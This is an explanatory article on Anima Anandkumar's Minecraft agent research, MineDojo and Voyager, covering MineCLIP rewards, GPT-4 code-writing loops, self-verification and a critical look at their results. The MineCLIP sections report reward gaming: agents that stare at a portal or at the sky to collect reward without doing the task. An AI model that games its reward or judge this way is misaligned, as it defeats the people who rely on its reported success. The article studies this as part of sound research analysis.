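# Anima Anandkumar's Minecraft agent research: MineDojo and Voyager

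## Minecraft as a test bed and the MineDojo framework

MineDojo and Voyager are two research projects on AI agents that play the video game Minecraft. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), helped supervise both. MineDojo (2022) gave researchers a version of the game that programs can play, thousands of tasks to attempt in it, and a large collection of internet videos and text about the game. Voyager (2023) used GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), to choose tasks and write the code to carry them out. An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text, including program code.

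During this period Anandkumar was a Caltech professor and also directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, according to *Anima Anandkumar*, a profile from IQIM, a Caltech physics institute. Agents are a secondary part of her research. She invented neural operators, which are neural networks that model physical processes such as fluid flow, according to Caltech's biography *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*. She used them to build a fast weather model. She has since left Nvidia and co-founded Accelerated Understanding, a start-up that builds AI models of physical processes. Business Standard covered the start-up in *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026).

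MineDojo's first author is Linxi "Jim" Fan of Nvidia, and Anandkumar shares credit for "equal advising" with Yuke Zhu of Nvidia and the University of Texas at Austin. *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) lists Guanzhi Wang, then a Caltech doctoral student, as first author, and Anandkumar shares the advising credit with Fan. Wang was not formally her student. In the acknowledgements to the doctoral thesis *Building Foundation Agents with Internet Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang names two other Caltech professors as advisors, thanks Anandkumar as a mentor, and describes Fan as often working as a co-advisor. Anandkumar was therefore one of two senior supervisors on each project.

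### Why a game without a score

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a real or simulated body and observes the results. Examples include robots and programs that control game characters. Researchers usually train such agents with reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to reward.

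RL works well when the reward can be clearly specified, such as a win or loss in Go or the score in an Atari game. But Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *MINEDOJO* that these successes had produced specialist agents, which learned from scratch in closed worlds with a few objectives and stopped improving once they had mastered those objectives.

In Minecraft, the player explores a three-dimensional world of blocks, newly generated for each game, and can mine materials, craft tools, fight monsters or build a castle. There is no score to maximise and no story to finish. Researchers call such a setting open-ended because it has no fixed final goal, so there is always another task to find. Tools, however, come in a strict order known as the tech tree (wood, stone, iron, diamond), and a player needs each level to reach the next. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) noted in *MCU*, a later Minecraft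 benchmark, that obtaining a diamond involves more than 20 sub-goals and often takes hours.

Minecraft has no score, however, so reinforcement learning has no built-in reward to learn from. A programmer can, with some effort, write a reward for "milk a cow", but nobody knows how to write one for "build a haunted house with zombie inside", which is one of MineDojo's tasks. Writing thousands of such rewards by hand would also be impractical. Fan and colleagues proposed getting a reward signal from people who already play the game and talk about it online.

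### The simulator, the tasks and the data

MineDojo's simulator is a programming interface on top of the real game. It extends MineRL, an earlier open-source package that tailored an agent's inputs and controls to each task. MineDojo uses the same inputs and controls for every task, so one agent can attempt them all. At each step, the agent receives the screen image, its inventory, health, position and compass heading, and the 3 × 3 × 3 cube of blocks around it. It then chooses one movement and, optionally, one other action, such as attacking, crafting or placing a block. Researchers can set the terrain, weather and starting equipment. They can also send the agent to the Nether and the End, two other Minecraft worlds that MineRL did not natively support.

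The tasks fall into two groups. For the 1,581 programmatic tasks, a piece of code can check success by looking at the state of the game. Formally, Fan and colleagues define each one as

$$T = (G, \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{I}, f_S, f_R)$$

where $G$ is the goal in English, $\mathcal{G}$ is optional written guidance, $\mathcal{I}$ is the starting situation, $f_S$ is the test that returns success or failure, and $f_R$ is a hand-written reward that exists for only a few tasks. Templates generated the goals in four categories: surviving, harvesting, climbing the tech tree and combat. One further task, defeating the Ender Dragon, stands apart as a "moonshot", since it can take a human player days.

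The 1,560 creative tasks, about half the total, have no $f_S$ and no $f_R$. The team wrote 216 of them by hand, took 1,042 from the titles and descriptions of YouTube tutorials, and generated the remaining 302 with GPT-3, an earlier LLM. This produced many tasks with little effort, but the quality suffered. Zheng and colleagues reviewed the list and found many repeats (building a nether portal appears twice) and many tasks that they judged impossible even for people. The advertised "thousands of tasks" is therefore an accurate count but overstates the usable variety. The creative tasks also came with no ready-made way to run and score an attempt.

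The data is the largest part of the project. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, with 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of transcript. They added 6,735 pages from the Minecraft wiki and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. In their own experiments, they trained only on the videos. They left the wiki pages, which include complete crafting recipes, and the Reddit threads for other researchers to use.

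### How MineCLIP turns videos into a reward

YouTube videos show good play but don't record which keys the player pressed, so an agent cannot copy the actions directly. Fan and colleagues instead used MineCLIP, a reward model, which is a trained model that scores behaviour in place of a hand-written reward. MineCLIP scores how well a short video clip matches a sentence. It is built on CLIP, an OpenAI model that does the same for still images and captions.

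The team first built training pairs. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft objects and creatures and extracted 640,000 passages that mentioned them. They paired each passage with 16 frames sampled from a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around the moment the narrator spoke the words. This method assumes that people tend to talk about what is on screen.

Next, one network turns the 16 frames into a vector (a list of numbers) and another turns the text into a vector of the same length. In one version of MineCLIP the video network simply averages the frames, which throws away their order. In the other, an attention layer reads the frames as a sequence. Training adjusts both networks so that a clip's vector lies close to that of its own transcript and far from the others. The objective that does this is called InfoNCE. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly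 Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, who later retrained MineCLIP, set out the formula. In simpler notation, for clip number $i$ in a training batch of $B$ pairs, it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,v_i \cdot t_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,v_i \cdot t_j/\lambda}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the clip's vector, $t_i$ is the vector of its own transcript, the other $t_j$ belong to the other clips in the batch, and $\lambda$ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. The fraction is the probability that the model picks the right transcript out of the batch. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this fraction, plus that of $q_i$, the matching fraction with the roles of video and text swapped:

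$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \left( \log p_i + \log q_i \right)$$

Once trained, MineCLIP watches the agent play. At every step it takes the agent's latest 16 frames and compares them with the instruction ("shear a sheep") and with a set of wrong instructions ("milk a cow", "hunt a sheep"). This gives a probability $P_G$ that the footage shows the right task. For tasks that involve moving creatures, the reward is

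$$r = \max\left(P_G - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of instructions in the comparison. With four of them, blind guessing would give 0.25, so a probability of 0.6 earns 0.35 and anything under 0.25 earns nothing. This small correction turned out to matter a great deal. Without it, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to zero.

For stationary objects such as a portal, the agent learned to collect reward under this formula by staring at the object from a distance. Fan and colleagues therefore rewarded only improvement in these tasks, using $r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$.

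The agent learns through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RL algorithm that limits how much the agent's behaviour changes at each update. Because MineCLIP has 150 million parameters and runs at every step, practice takes a lot of computation. So the team alternated PPO with self-imitation, in which the agent trains on its own best past attempts. They also penalised jerky movement, because an untrained agent swings the camera about and MineCLIP's scores were less reliable on footage so unlike the YouTube videos it was trained on.

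### The twelve-task experiment

Fan and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in three groups and trained one agent per group. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and tested every resulting agent for 200 episodes. The tasks are short. In a hunting task, the agent starts with a diamond sword in hand and the animals nearby. The agent can only move, look, attack and use the item it holds. It cannot craft, so the experiment does not test progress through the tech tree.

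On the eight programmatic tasks, the MineCLIP agent also received a reward for succeeding. The comparison agents used a hand-written reward with access to exact distances inside the simulator, the success reward alone ("sparse"), or the original CLIP without Minecraft training. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the spread across seeds, for the attention version of MineCLIP.

| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written | Sparse | Original CLIP |
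|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Combat spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Combat pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
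| Combat Enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | none | none | 26.3 |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | none | none | 9.9 |
| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | none | none | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | none | none | 0.0 |

MineCLIP did far better than the sparse reward on most of the eight programmatic tasks, so the videos supplied a usable training signal. The original CLIP was useless on all eight, so the training on game footage was necessary, probably because a Minecraft cow looks very little like a real one.

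The claim that MineCLIP is "competitive" with hand-written rewards is weaker. It rests on a paired t-test over the eight programmatic tasks, which checks whether the average gap between the two methods is larger than chance would explain, given how much the gaps vary. The p-value was 0.3991, far above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Fan and colleagues concluded that the methods are comparable. But a high p-value doesn't show that there is no difference, and with only eight tasks, whose gaps range from 35 points in MineCLIP's favour to 40 points against, the test would miss all but a very large one. The average success rate is 37% for MineCLIP and 45% for the hand-written rewards, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 points worse for MineCLIP to 12 points better. On both sheep tasks, the hand-written reward was more than four times as successful.

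Fan and colleagues also report that MineCLIP beat the hand-written reward on three tasks, with a relative gain of up to 73%, on hunting cows. The attention version of MineCLIP beat the hand-written reward on only two tasks, one of them by less than two points. The third task is presumably the zombie fight, where the simpler averaging version reached 72.3%, although that version never succeeded in hunting a cow.

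Jiang and colleagues later tested the released MineCLIP on eight benchmark tasks they chose, with four seeds each. It succeeded 57% to 84% of the time at milking, shearing and fighting, but hunting success was only 28.5% for sheep, 11.6% for cows, 1.5% for pigs and zero for chickens. The drop from the original 83.5% to 11.6% on cows suggests that the original figure depended heavily on experimental details. It isn't a clean failure to replicate, because Jiang and colleagues used a different training setup and were promoting a rival model.

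The agent that was supposed to hunt chickens kept looking at the sky, apparently because MineCLIP gave the sky a high score. Jiang and colleagues blame mismatched training pairs, in which the narrator talks about one thing while the screen shows another. They also found that MineCLIP's score mostly reflects whether the right animal is in view and only weakly reflects the agent's progress. That is enough for milking a cow that stands still, but hunting a fleeing animal takes several rounds of chasing. When they cleaned the data and trained the model to give higher scores to larger, and so nearer, targets, success on the four hunts rose to between 26% and 46%. They had to assemble their own clips because Fan and colleagues had not released the 640,000 pairs used to train MineCLIP.

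### MineCLIP as its own judge

The four creative tasks have no coded success test, so Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to judge whether the agent had succeeded. MineCLIP had also supplied the reward during training, so an agent that had learned to score highly on it without doing the task would have been counted as successful.

To check MineCLIP as a judge, the team had people put together 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each of the four tasks, and MineCLIP's labels matched theirs almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "success" labels that were correct with the share of real successes it identified, was between 97.4 and 100 out of 100. This largely answers the worry for digging holes and laying carpet, but not completely. A model that labels a fixed set of attempts accurately can still mislabel the attempts of an agent trained against it, and the chicken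 hunter shows that MineCLIP can make this mistake.

Agreement also falls as the tasks get harder. On video segments of five more complex activities, F1 scores included 95.9 for riding a minecart, 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house. The original CLIP, with no Minecraft training, scored 52.9 on the house. In a stricter test, Zheng and colleagues showed expert players pairs of attempts at the same task, asked which was better, and checked whether MineCLIP agreed. Its average F1 was 34.6, against 84.0 for a judge they built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that can read images. MineCLIP scored zero on exploration tasks, although finding an ocean and finding a portal were two of the four tasks on which it had looked nearly perfect, so recognizing an ocean is evidently much easier than judging how well a player searched for one.

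MineCLIP worked as an evaluation method when success was visible in a few frames. It mostly could not evaluate the more interesting creative tasks, such as building a haunted house or a working calculator. Fan and colleagues called it a proof of concept and said that human judgment remained important.

### New tasks and new surroundings

The larger goal was an agent that could follow unfamiliar instructions, so Fan and colleagues trained a single agent on all 12 tasks. It did better than the separate agents on six tasks (success at shearing sheep rose from 12.1% to 73.5%) and worse on four (success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 46.8%). They then tested it on two new commands, which MineCLIP could score without any change. The agent succeeded at "hunt pig" 1.3% of the time and at "harvest spider string" 1.6% of the time, even though it had already learned to hunt cows and sheep and to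 fight spiders.

After further training on the MineCLIP reward, with about 5% of the original number of samples, success on the two new tasks rose to 46.0% and 36.5%. An agent trained from scratch on the same number of samples reached 0% and 12.5%. The first agent could therefore reuse some of what it had learned earlier, but only after practising each new task. Unfamiliar weather, light and terrain reduced success less than new tasks did. Under these conditions, success at hunting cows fell from 83.5% to 55.9%, and success at milking them did not fall.

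### Reception and stated risks

MineDojo won one of the two outstanding paper awards in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The other went to LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022). The track accepted 163 of 447 submissions that year (NeurIPS, 2022). Anandkumar served on the main track's awards committee, but a separate committee handled datasets and benchmarks. The award citation mentions MineDojo's learning algorithm but focuses on the simulator, the tasks and the data. That emphasis seems right given the results above, and Voyager later used the simulator but not MineCLIP.

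The paper's statement on societal impact is short and concerns the data. Fan and colleagues warn that their scraped videos and posts inevitably include offensive material. They ran an automatic toxicity filter over video titles, video descriptions and Reddit content, but expected some bias and abuse to remain. They add that pre-trained models such as CLIP carry harmful stereotypes of their own, and ask other researchers to use their judgment. The statement does not cover risks that might come from the "generally capable" agents the project was meant to produce.

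## How Voyager sets its own tasks, writes code and stores skills

MineDojo's agent learned by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour, but Voyager doesn't train a network. It exchanges text with GPT-4 and has no access to the model's weights, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by "blackbox" queries. Voyager stores what it learns from playing outside the model, in a record of past tasks and a growing collection of programs. Researchers call the software around a language model scaffolding when it gives the model memory, tools and repeated attempts without changing its weights. According to The Decoder's *Minecraft bot Voyager programs itself using GPT-4*, Fan said that "training" now means running code and the "trained model" is the collection of skills.

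Voyager's actions also differ from those of MineDojo's agent, which chose a movement and perhaps one other action at every step. Each Voyager action is a whole JavaScript program that runs through Mineflayer, an open-source toolkit for controlling Minecraft bots. A single program can find a tree, chop it down and craft planks from the wood. Wang and colleagues chose code because programs can describe long sequences of actions and call one another.

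### The loop

Voyager repeats the steps below for as long as it runs. This is a simplified version of the published pseudocode.

```
repeat:
    task = propose_task(state, completed_tasks, failed_tasks)
    code, messages, errors, critique = nothing yet

    up to 4 times:
        skills = find_5_relevant_skills(task, messages)
        code = write_code(task, state, skills,
                          code, messages, errors, critique)
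        state, messages, errors = run(code)
        success, critique = verify(task, state)
        if success: leave the inner loop

    if success: store code; add task to completed_tasks
    otherwise:  add task to failed_tasks
```

The limit of four rounds covers the first attempt and three repairs. Wang and colleagues measure Voyager's speed in prompting iterations, and each pass through the inner loop counts as one. This count excludes the additional GPT-4 call used for verification in each round.

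GPT-4 proposes the tasks, writes the code and verifies the results in separate calls with separate prompts. To save money, the team did not keep a running conversation, so GPT-4 has access to an earlier round only if the scaffolding copies it into the new prompt. GPT-3.5, an older model that cost about a fifteenth as much, handles simpler jobs such as answering questions about the game. The team set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1 for a little more variety.

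### Choosing the next task

Voyager uses a component called the automatic curriculum to propose tasks. Its prompt to GPT-4 contains an overall goal, "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and an instruction to choose a next task that is novel but not too hard. GPT-4 also receives the agent's current state and the lists of completed and failed tasks. It returns brief reasoning and a single task in a fixed format, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]".

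The state is a text description of the agent's inventory and equipment, the blocks and creatures within 32 blocks, any chests it has seen, the type of terrain, the time of day, and its health, hunger and position. GPT-4 can therefore adapt the task to the surroundings. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

Wang and colleagues used a warm-up schedule that gives GPT-4 more of this information as the agent completes more tasks, so that the agent begins with basic skills and moves on to more varied ones.

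| Tasks completed | Information added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Basic items in the inventory (such as logs, planks, coal and pickaxes), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Other blocks seen recently, type of terrain |
| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers about the game |

GPT-3.5 writes between five and ten questions, such as how to obtain diamond ore, and then answers them. Voyager can look up the answers in the wiki pages that MineDojo collected, but Wang and colleagues describe this as optional because GPT-3.5 already understood the game well. Voyager does not have to work out by trial and error that iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, because the language models already contain most of that knowledge. The loop mainly turns it into working programs.

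Wang and colleagues compare the curriculum to novelty search, a family of methods that reward an agent for doing something new rather than for getting closer to a fixed goal. Voyager, however, relies on GPT-4 to follow the instruction and avoid repeating the tasks on its list, and has no numerical reward for novelty.

### Writing and repairing code

GPT-4 writes each program from the task, general advice from GPT-3.5 on how to do it, the agent's state, a set of ready-made functions and the five retrieved skills. From the second round on, it also receives its previous program and the results. It first explains why the last attempt failed, then writes a plan, and then writes a JavaScript function. The prompt includes instructions to make the function reusable, check the inventory before relying on an item, report progress in the in-game chat and avoid infinite loops.

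Running the program produces chat messages that show how far it got and, if an instruction is invalid, errors from the JavaScript interpreter that runs the code. In one example, a program for crafting a stone shovel produced messages that it needed two more sticks and could not make sticks without two more planks. GPT-4 rewrote the program to count the sticks and planks first and, if necessary, chop a log and craft what was missing.

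In the paper's example of an interpreter error, GPT-4 wrote a program called `craftAcaciaAxe`, which tried to craft an "acacia axe" from three acacia planks and two sticks. Minecraft has acacia wood but no acacia axe, because an axe made from any type of plank is a wooden axe. The program stopped and reported the error "No item named acacia_axe" and the line where it occurred. Voyager put the error and the old program into the next prompt. GPT-4 then renamed the function `craftWoodenAxe` and changed the requested item to a wooden axe, keeping the same ingredients. Voyager stores a program like this only if the verification step finds that it completed the task.

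The error message was so useful partly because the researchers wrote the crafting function to check whether an item exists. They also added many chat messages and other checks to the functions that GPT-4 could call.

### Checking whether the task is done

MineDojo used code to test whether an agent had completed a programmatic task. Voyager's tasks are proposed by GPT-4 during play, so nobody can write such tests in advance. Voyager instead uses self-verification, in which a separate GPT-4 call receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run. The call returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false and, if the task failed, a critique with advice for the next attempt.

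Most verdicts depend on the inventory. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the task is to mine three wood logs, and two oak logs plus two spruce logs count as a success because they make four in total. In another, the agent has enough planks and sticks for a wooden pickaxe but no pickaxe, so the correct verdict is failure, and the critique explains how to craft one. For tasks that leave nothing in the inventory, the prompt lists other evidence, such as a full hunger bar as proof that the agent has eaten.

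### Storing and reusing programs

When a program passes, Voyager adds it to the skill library. GPT-3.5 first describes in at most six sentences what the program does. Another OpenAI model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The embedding is the key Voyager uses to search the library, and the program is the value the search returns.

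To find skills for a new task, Voyager embeds GPT-3.5's advice on the task together with any recent messages from the game, then retrieves the five skills whose descriptions match best. In lecture slides from October 2023, Voyager co-author Yuqi Xie shows the search for crafting an iron pickaxe. The advice mentions iron ingots and sticks, and the search returns programs for smelting iron, crafting sticks, making a crafting table, making a furnace and crafting a wooden pickaxe. In a test with 309 samples, the right skill was among the top five results 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

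New programs can call old ones. The stored skill `smeltFiveRawIron` first checks the inventory for a furnace and, if there isn't one, calls an earlier skill, `craftFurnace`. It then finds a free spot, places the furnace and smelts the iron with coal. GPT-4 didn't have to write the furnace-making code again, and a later program for crafting iron armour could call `smeltFiveRawIron`.

Wang and colleagues argue that the library also reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities as it trains on new tasks. This follows almost directly from the design, because adding a program doesn't change the ones already stored. The search could still fail to find a skill when the agent needs it.

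The skills are often narrow. *Minecraft Gameplay And Voyager Seed Skills Research* (2026), a set of unofficial notes on the released code, lists programs called `mineThreeMoreOakLogs`, `mineFiveCoalOres` and `killTwoPigs`. Although GPT-4 was told to write generic functions, many of the programs include the exact numbers from their original tasks. They are still useful as examples, since GPT-4 can read a program for killing two pigs and write a similar one for sheep.

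### What people supplied

Voyager plays without human help once it starts, but it depends on a good deal of earlier human work. The most important part is the set of control primitives, functions that carry out common actions:

- `mineBlock` finds blocks of a given type within 32 blocks of the agent, then goes to them, mines them and collects the result.
- `craftItem` walks to a crafting table and follows the recipe.
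- `killMob` finds the nearest creature of a given type, attacks it and picks up whatever it drops.
- `exploreUntil` moves in one direction until the agent finds what it is looking for or runs out of time.

Other primitives place blocks, smelt ore and use chests, and Mineflayer provides route-finding. GPT-4 therefore decides what to mine or fight but never has to aim, steer around obstacles or time a blow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, so they did not compare Voyager directly with agents that play from screen images using low-level controls.

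In Voyager, GPT-4 chose and combined basic actions that people had already written, such as `killMob`. The curriculum prompt also suggests tasks of the form "Kill [quantity] [mob]" and "Cook [quantity] [food]". Yee (2023), in *A Mine-Blowing Breakthrough*, quotes Fan on Voyager's ability to fight monsters and find food: "We did not preprogram any of these behaviors." This is fair if it means that nobody wrote Voyager's sequence of tasks or its finished skills.

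Voyager also has no vision, because the version of GPT-4 available to the team accepted only text. It uses a structured description of the game instead, which in some ways is better than a screen. For example, the published code for `mineBlock` searches by name and distance without checking whether a block is visible, so it can locate ore behind solid rock. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not cheat" and limits the search to 32 blocks.

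In other ways, the lack of vision is a serious limitation. GPT-4 cannot tell from an inventory whether a house has a roof, so the curriculum prompt rules out all building, placing, planting and trading tasks, even placing four torches. This excludes many of MineDojo's creative tasks, such as building a haunted house. Wang and colleagues did get Voyager to build a house and a nether portal with human help. In one setup, a person replaced self-verification by looking at the structure and telling GPT-4 what to fix. In the other, a person replaced the curriculum and divided the building work into small steps.

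The team also made survival easier. A bot that dies revives near the closest ground and keeps its inventory, which a player would drop under the normal rules. Voyager also automatically recovers its crafting table and furnace after each program. These choices keep a long experiment running, but they remove much of the penalty for a reckless plan.

### Where the loop breaks

Wang and colleagues report that the curriculum sometimes proposes impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword or chestplate, neither of which existed in the game. Nothing in the loop checks a proposed task against the list of real items, so the mistake only shows up once GPT-4 tries to write the code. Unlike an acacia axe, a copper sword has no obvious substitute, and Voyager can use up all four rounds before it records a failure.

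GPT-4 makes similar mistakes in its programs. It tends to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn, and it sometimes calls functions that don't exist. The loop is well suited to correcting these errors because the game or the interpreter reports them. If the agent still gets stuck, as it sometimes does, the curriculum can return to the task later.

People can also give Voyager a specific task and a saved skill library, and GPT-4 then divides the task into sub-goals. In the instructions released with the code under the name MineDojo, the team warns that this division is occasionally illogical and advises users to run it again if the sub-goals look wrong, so a person has to catch the error.

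Mistakes in verification are harder to detect. GPT-4 has to infer what happened from the agent's final state, often from a sign that usually accompanies success. In one of the prompt's examples, rotten flesh in the inventory shows that the agent killed a zombie, since zombies drop it. But the flesh could be left over from an earlier fight. In the published pseudocode, the verifier receives only the state after the program has run, so it cannot compare the inventory before and after. Wang and colleagues also report the opposite mistake, in which self-verification failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

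MineDojo's agent had a related problem, because training could teach it to score well on MineCLIP without doing the task. Voyager is less prone to this because it involves no training and GPT-4 has at most three chances to respond to a critique. Still, if Voyager mistakes a failure for a success, it adds a faulty program to its library, where later programs may call it. The opposite mistake only wastes a few rounds.

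Even a correct verdict only shows that the program worked once, from one starting position. The stored skill `craftWoodenPlanks`, which Wang and colleagues print as an example, contains a bug that such a check can miss. In outline, it does the following:

```
log_type = the first type of log found in the inventory
if there is none: call mineWoodLog
plank_type = the plank that matches log_type
call craftItem(plank_type)
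```

If the agent already has a log, the program works. If it doesn't, the program mines one but never updates `log_type`, which is still empty when the program looks up the matching plank. The call to `craftItem` then has no item name and fails. If the program were tested only with a log already in the inventory, this error would not appear, and Voyager would add the program to the library as a verified skill. Voyager could fix it later only if a new task triggered the error and GPT-4 traced it to the stored program.

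## What the Voyager experiments showed and how later tests bear on them

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times and stopped each run after 160 prompting iterations, each a single round of code generation. They measured how many different items the agent obtained, how quickly it reached each level of the tech tree and how far it travelled. In a second experiment, they tested whether the skill library helped with new tasks in a new world.

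### What "prior state of the art" meant

In early 2023 no language-model agent worked in Minecraft without modification, so the team adapted three general-purpose ones:

- ReAct has the model write out its reasoning before it acts. The team gave it the agent's state and the messages from the game.
- Reflexion adds a step in which the model reflects on its mistakes. It also received interpreter errors and Voyager's self-verification.
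- AutoGPT, a popular open-source tool, splits a large goal into subgoals and works through them. In the team's version, a subgoal counted as complete as soon as its code ran without an error, even if the agent had obtained nothing.

All three baselines were told to "explore the world and get as many items as possible", and none had the automatic curriculum or the skill library. They were therefore closer to versions of Voyager with parts missing than to competing Minecraft agents. Wang and colleagues blame the vague goal for the poor results of ReAct and Reflexion.

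The team did not compare Voyager with agents that play from screen images, such as OpenAI's VPT and the reinforcement learning agent DreamerV3. So the "prior SOTA" (state of the art) in the paper's abstract refers only to the best of three adapted text agents.

### The headline numbers

Voyager obtained 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs. AutoGPT obtained 11, 22 and 25, Reflexion five each time, and ReAct between two and four. Voyager averaged 62.7 items and AutoGPT 19.3, a ratio of 3.2. Wang and colleagues give the ratio as 3.3 in the original abstract, which matches the averages rounded to 63 and 19, but as 3.1 in the abstract on the NeurIPS 2023 site and in the version they published in a journal in 2024. Neither later abstract explains the change. The difference hardly matters, because Voyager's worst run still found more than twice as many items as AutoGPT's best.

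The table shows the average number of iterations each agent needed to make its first tool of each material, with the number of successful runs in brackets. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 ± 2 (3/3) | 11 ± 2 (3/3) | 21 ± 7 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 ± 2 (3/3) | 9 ± 4 (3/3) | 29 ± 11 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
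| AutoGPT | 92 ± 72 (3/3) | 94 ± 72 (3/3) | 135 ± 103 (3/3) | none (0/3) |

The most quoted claim about Voyager, that it was "up to 15.3× faster", comes from wooden tools, the easiest level, where AutoGPT needed 92 iterations and Voyager needed 6. The ratio falls to 8.5 for stone tools and 6.4 for iron.

AutoGPT's reported numbers are also inconsistent. If three runs all reached iron within 160 iterations and took 135 on average, their standard deviation could be at most about 43, not 103. The list of items from AutoGPT's first run also contains no tools, although the table credits AutoGPT with three successes out of three. Both discrepancies would make sense if that run continued past the limit, in which case one slow run accounts for a good part of the 15.3x speedup. Voyager was clearly faster, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

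Voyager made a diamond tool in only one of its three runs. It made a diamond sword in the third run, after 102 iterations.

Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents. The maps behind this claim show the places where each agent called GPT-4 and the smallest circle that encloses them. Voyager passed through 8, 5 and 12 types of terrain in its three runs, and AutoGPT passed through 4, 1 and 4.

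### Which parts mattered most

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they removed or replaced one part of Voyager at a time and counted the items again to see what each part contributed.

The largest drop, 93%, came from replacing the automatic curriculum with a random one. The random version picked each task from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so it could set an iron chestplate as the task for an agent with an empty inventory. The drop shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4 has to choose it. The team's manual curriculum, which also did worse than GPT-4's, is a more useful comparison. But its ten steps led to mining one diamond, while the team scored it on the variety of items the agent obtained, and a person aiming for variety would have written a different list.

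Removing self-verification cut the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%, more than removing any other type of feedback. Part of this drop probably came from the test's design. Without self-verification, Voyager couldn't tell when it had finished a task, so it spent four rounds on every task, including those it had solved in the first. That limited it to 40 tasks in 160 iterations. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of catching failures from the benefit of saving rounds.

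Voyager also did better when GPT-4 wrote its code. The full version found 5.7 times as many items as a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code and GPT-4 was still used for everything else. A later release of GPT-4 performed about as well as the original.

The skill library had a smaller effect. Without it, Voyager's progress levelled off late in the run. The table above shows almost no difference for wooden and stone tools and a modest one for iron. Voyager reached the diamond level once with the library and never without it, which is too little evidence to draw a conclusion from.

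### What the library added in a new world

The second experiment is the best test of whether Voyager's stored programs are useful later. Wang and colleagues started the agent with an empty inventory in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals. Each agent had three attempts per task, with at most 50 iterations per attempt.

| Task | Voyager | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
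|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) | 39 (1/3) |
| Golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3/3) | 30 ± 9 (3/3) | 30 (1/3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3/3) | 27 ± 9 (3/3) | none (0/3) |
| Compass | 18 ± 2 (3/3) | 26 ± 3 (3/3) | 30 (2/3) |

Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its skill library and in 11 of 12 without it. So the library mostly made Voyager faster, by 6 to 17 iterations per task. GPT-4 could write the necessary programs from scratch, given the control functions and a few rounds of feedback.

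AutoGPT solved none of the tasks on its own but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library. This is better evidence that the stored programs are useful, because a different agent could use them. It also suggests that a library can't replace the rest of Voyager's loop, since Voyager did much better without the library than AutoGPT did with it.

The tasks were new but similar to earlier ones. During the exploration runs, Voyager had already made a diamond sword, smelted gold, filled a bucket with water and crafted a clock. Most of the work in making either a diamond pickaxe or a diamond sword is finding the diamonds.

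### How much GPT-4 already knew

Minecraft is one of the most discussed games on the internet, and GPT-4 learned from internet text. One objection is therefore that Voyager was recalling how to play and learned very little. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum draws on the "internet-scale knowledge" in GPT-4.

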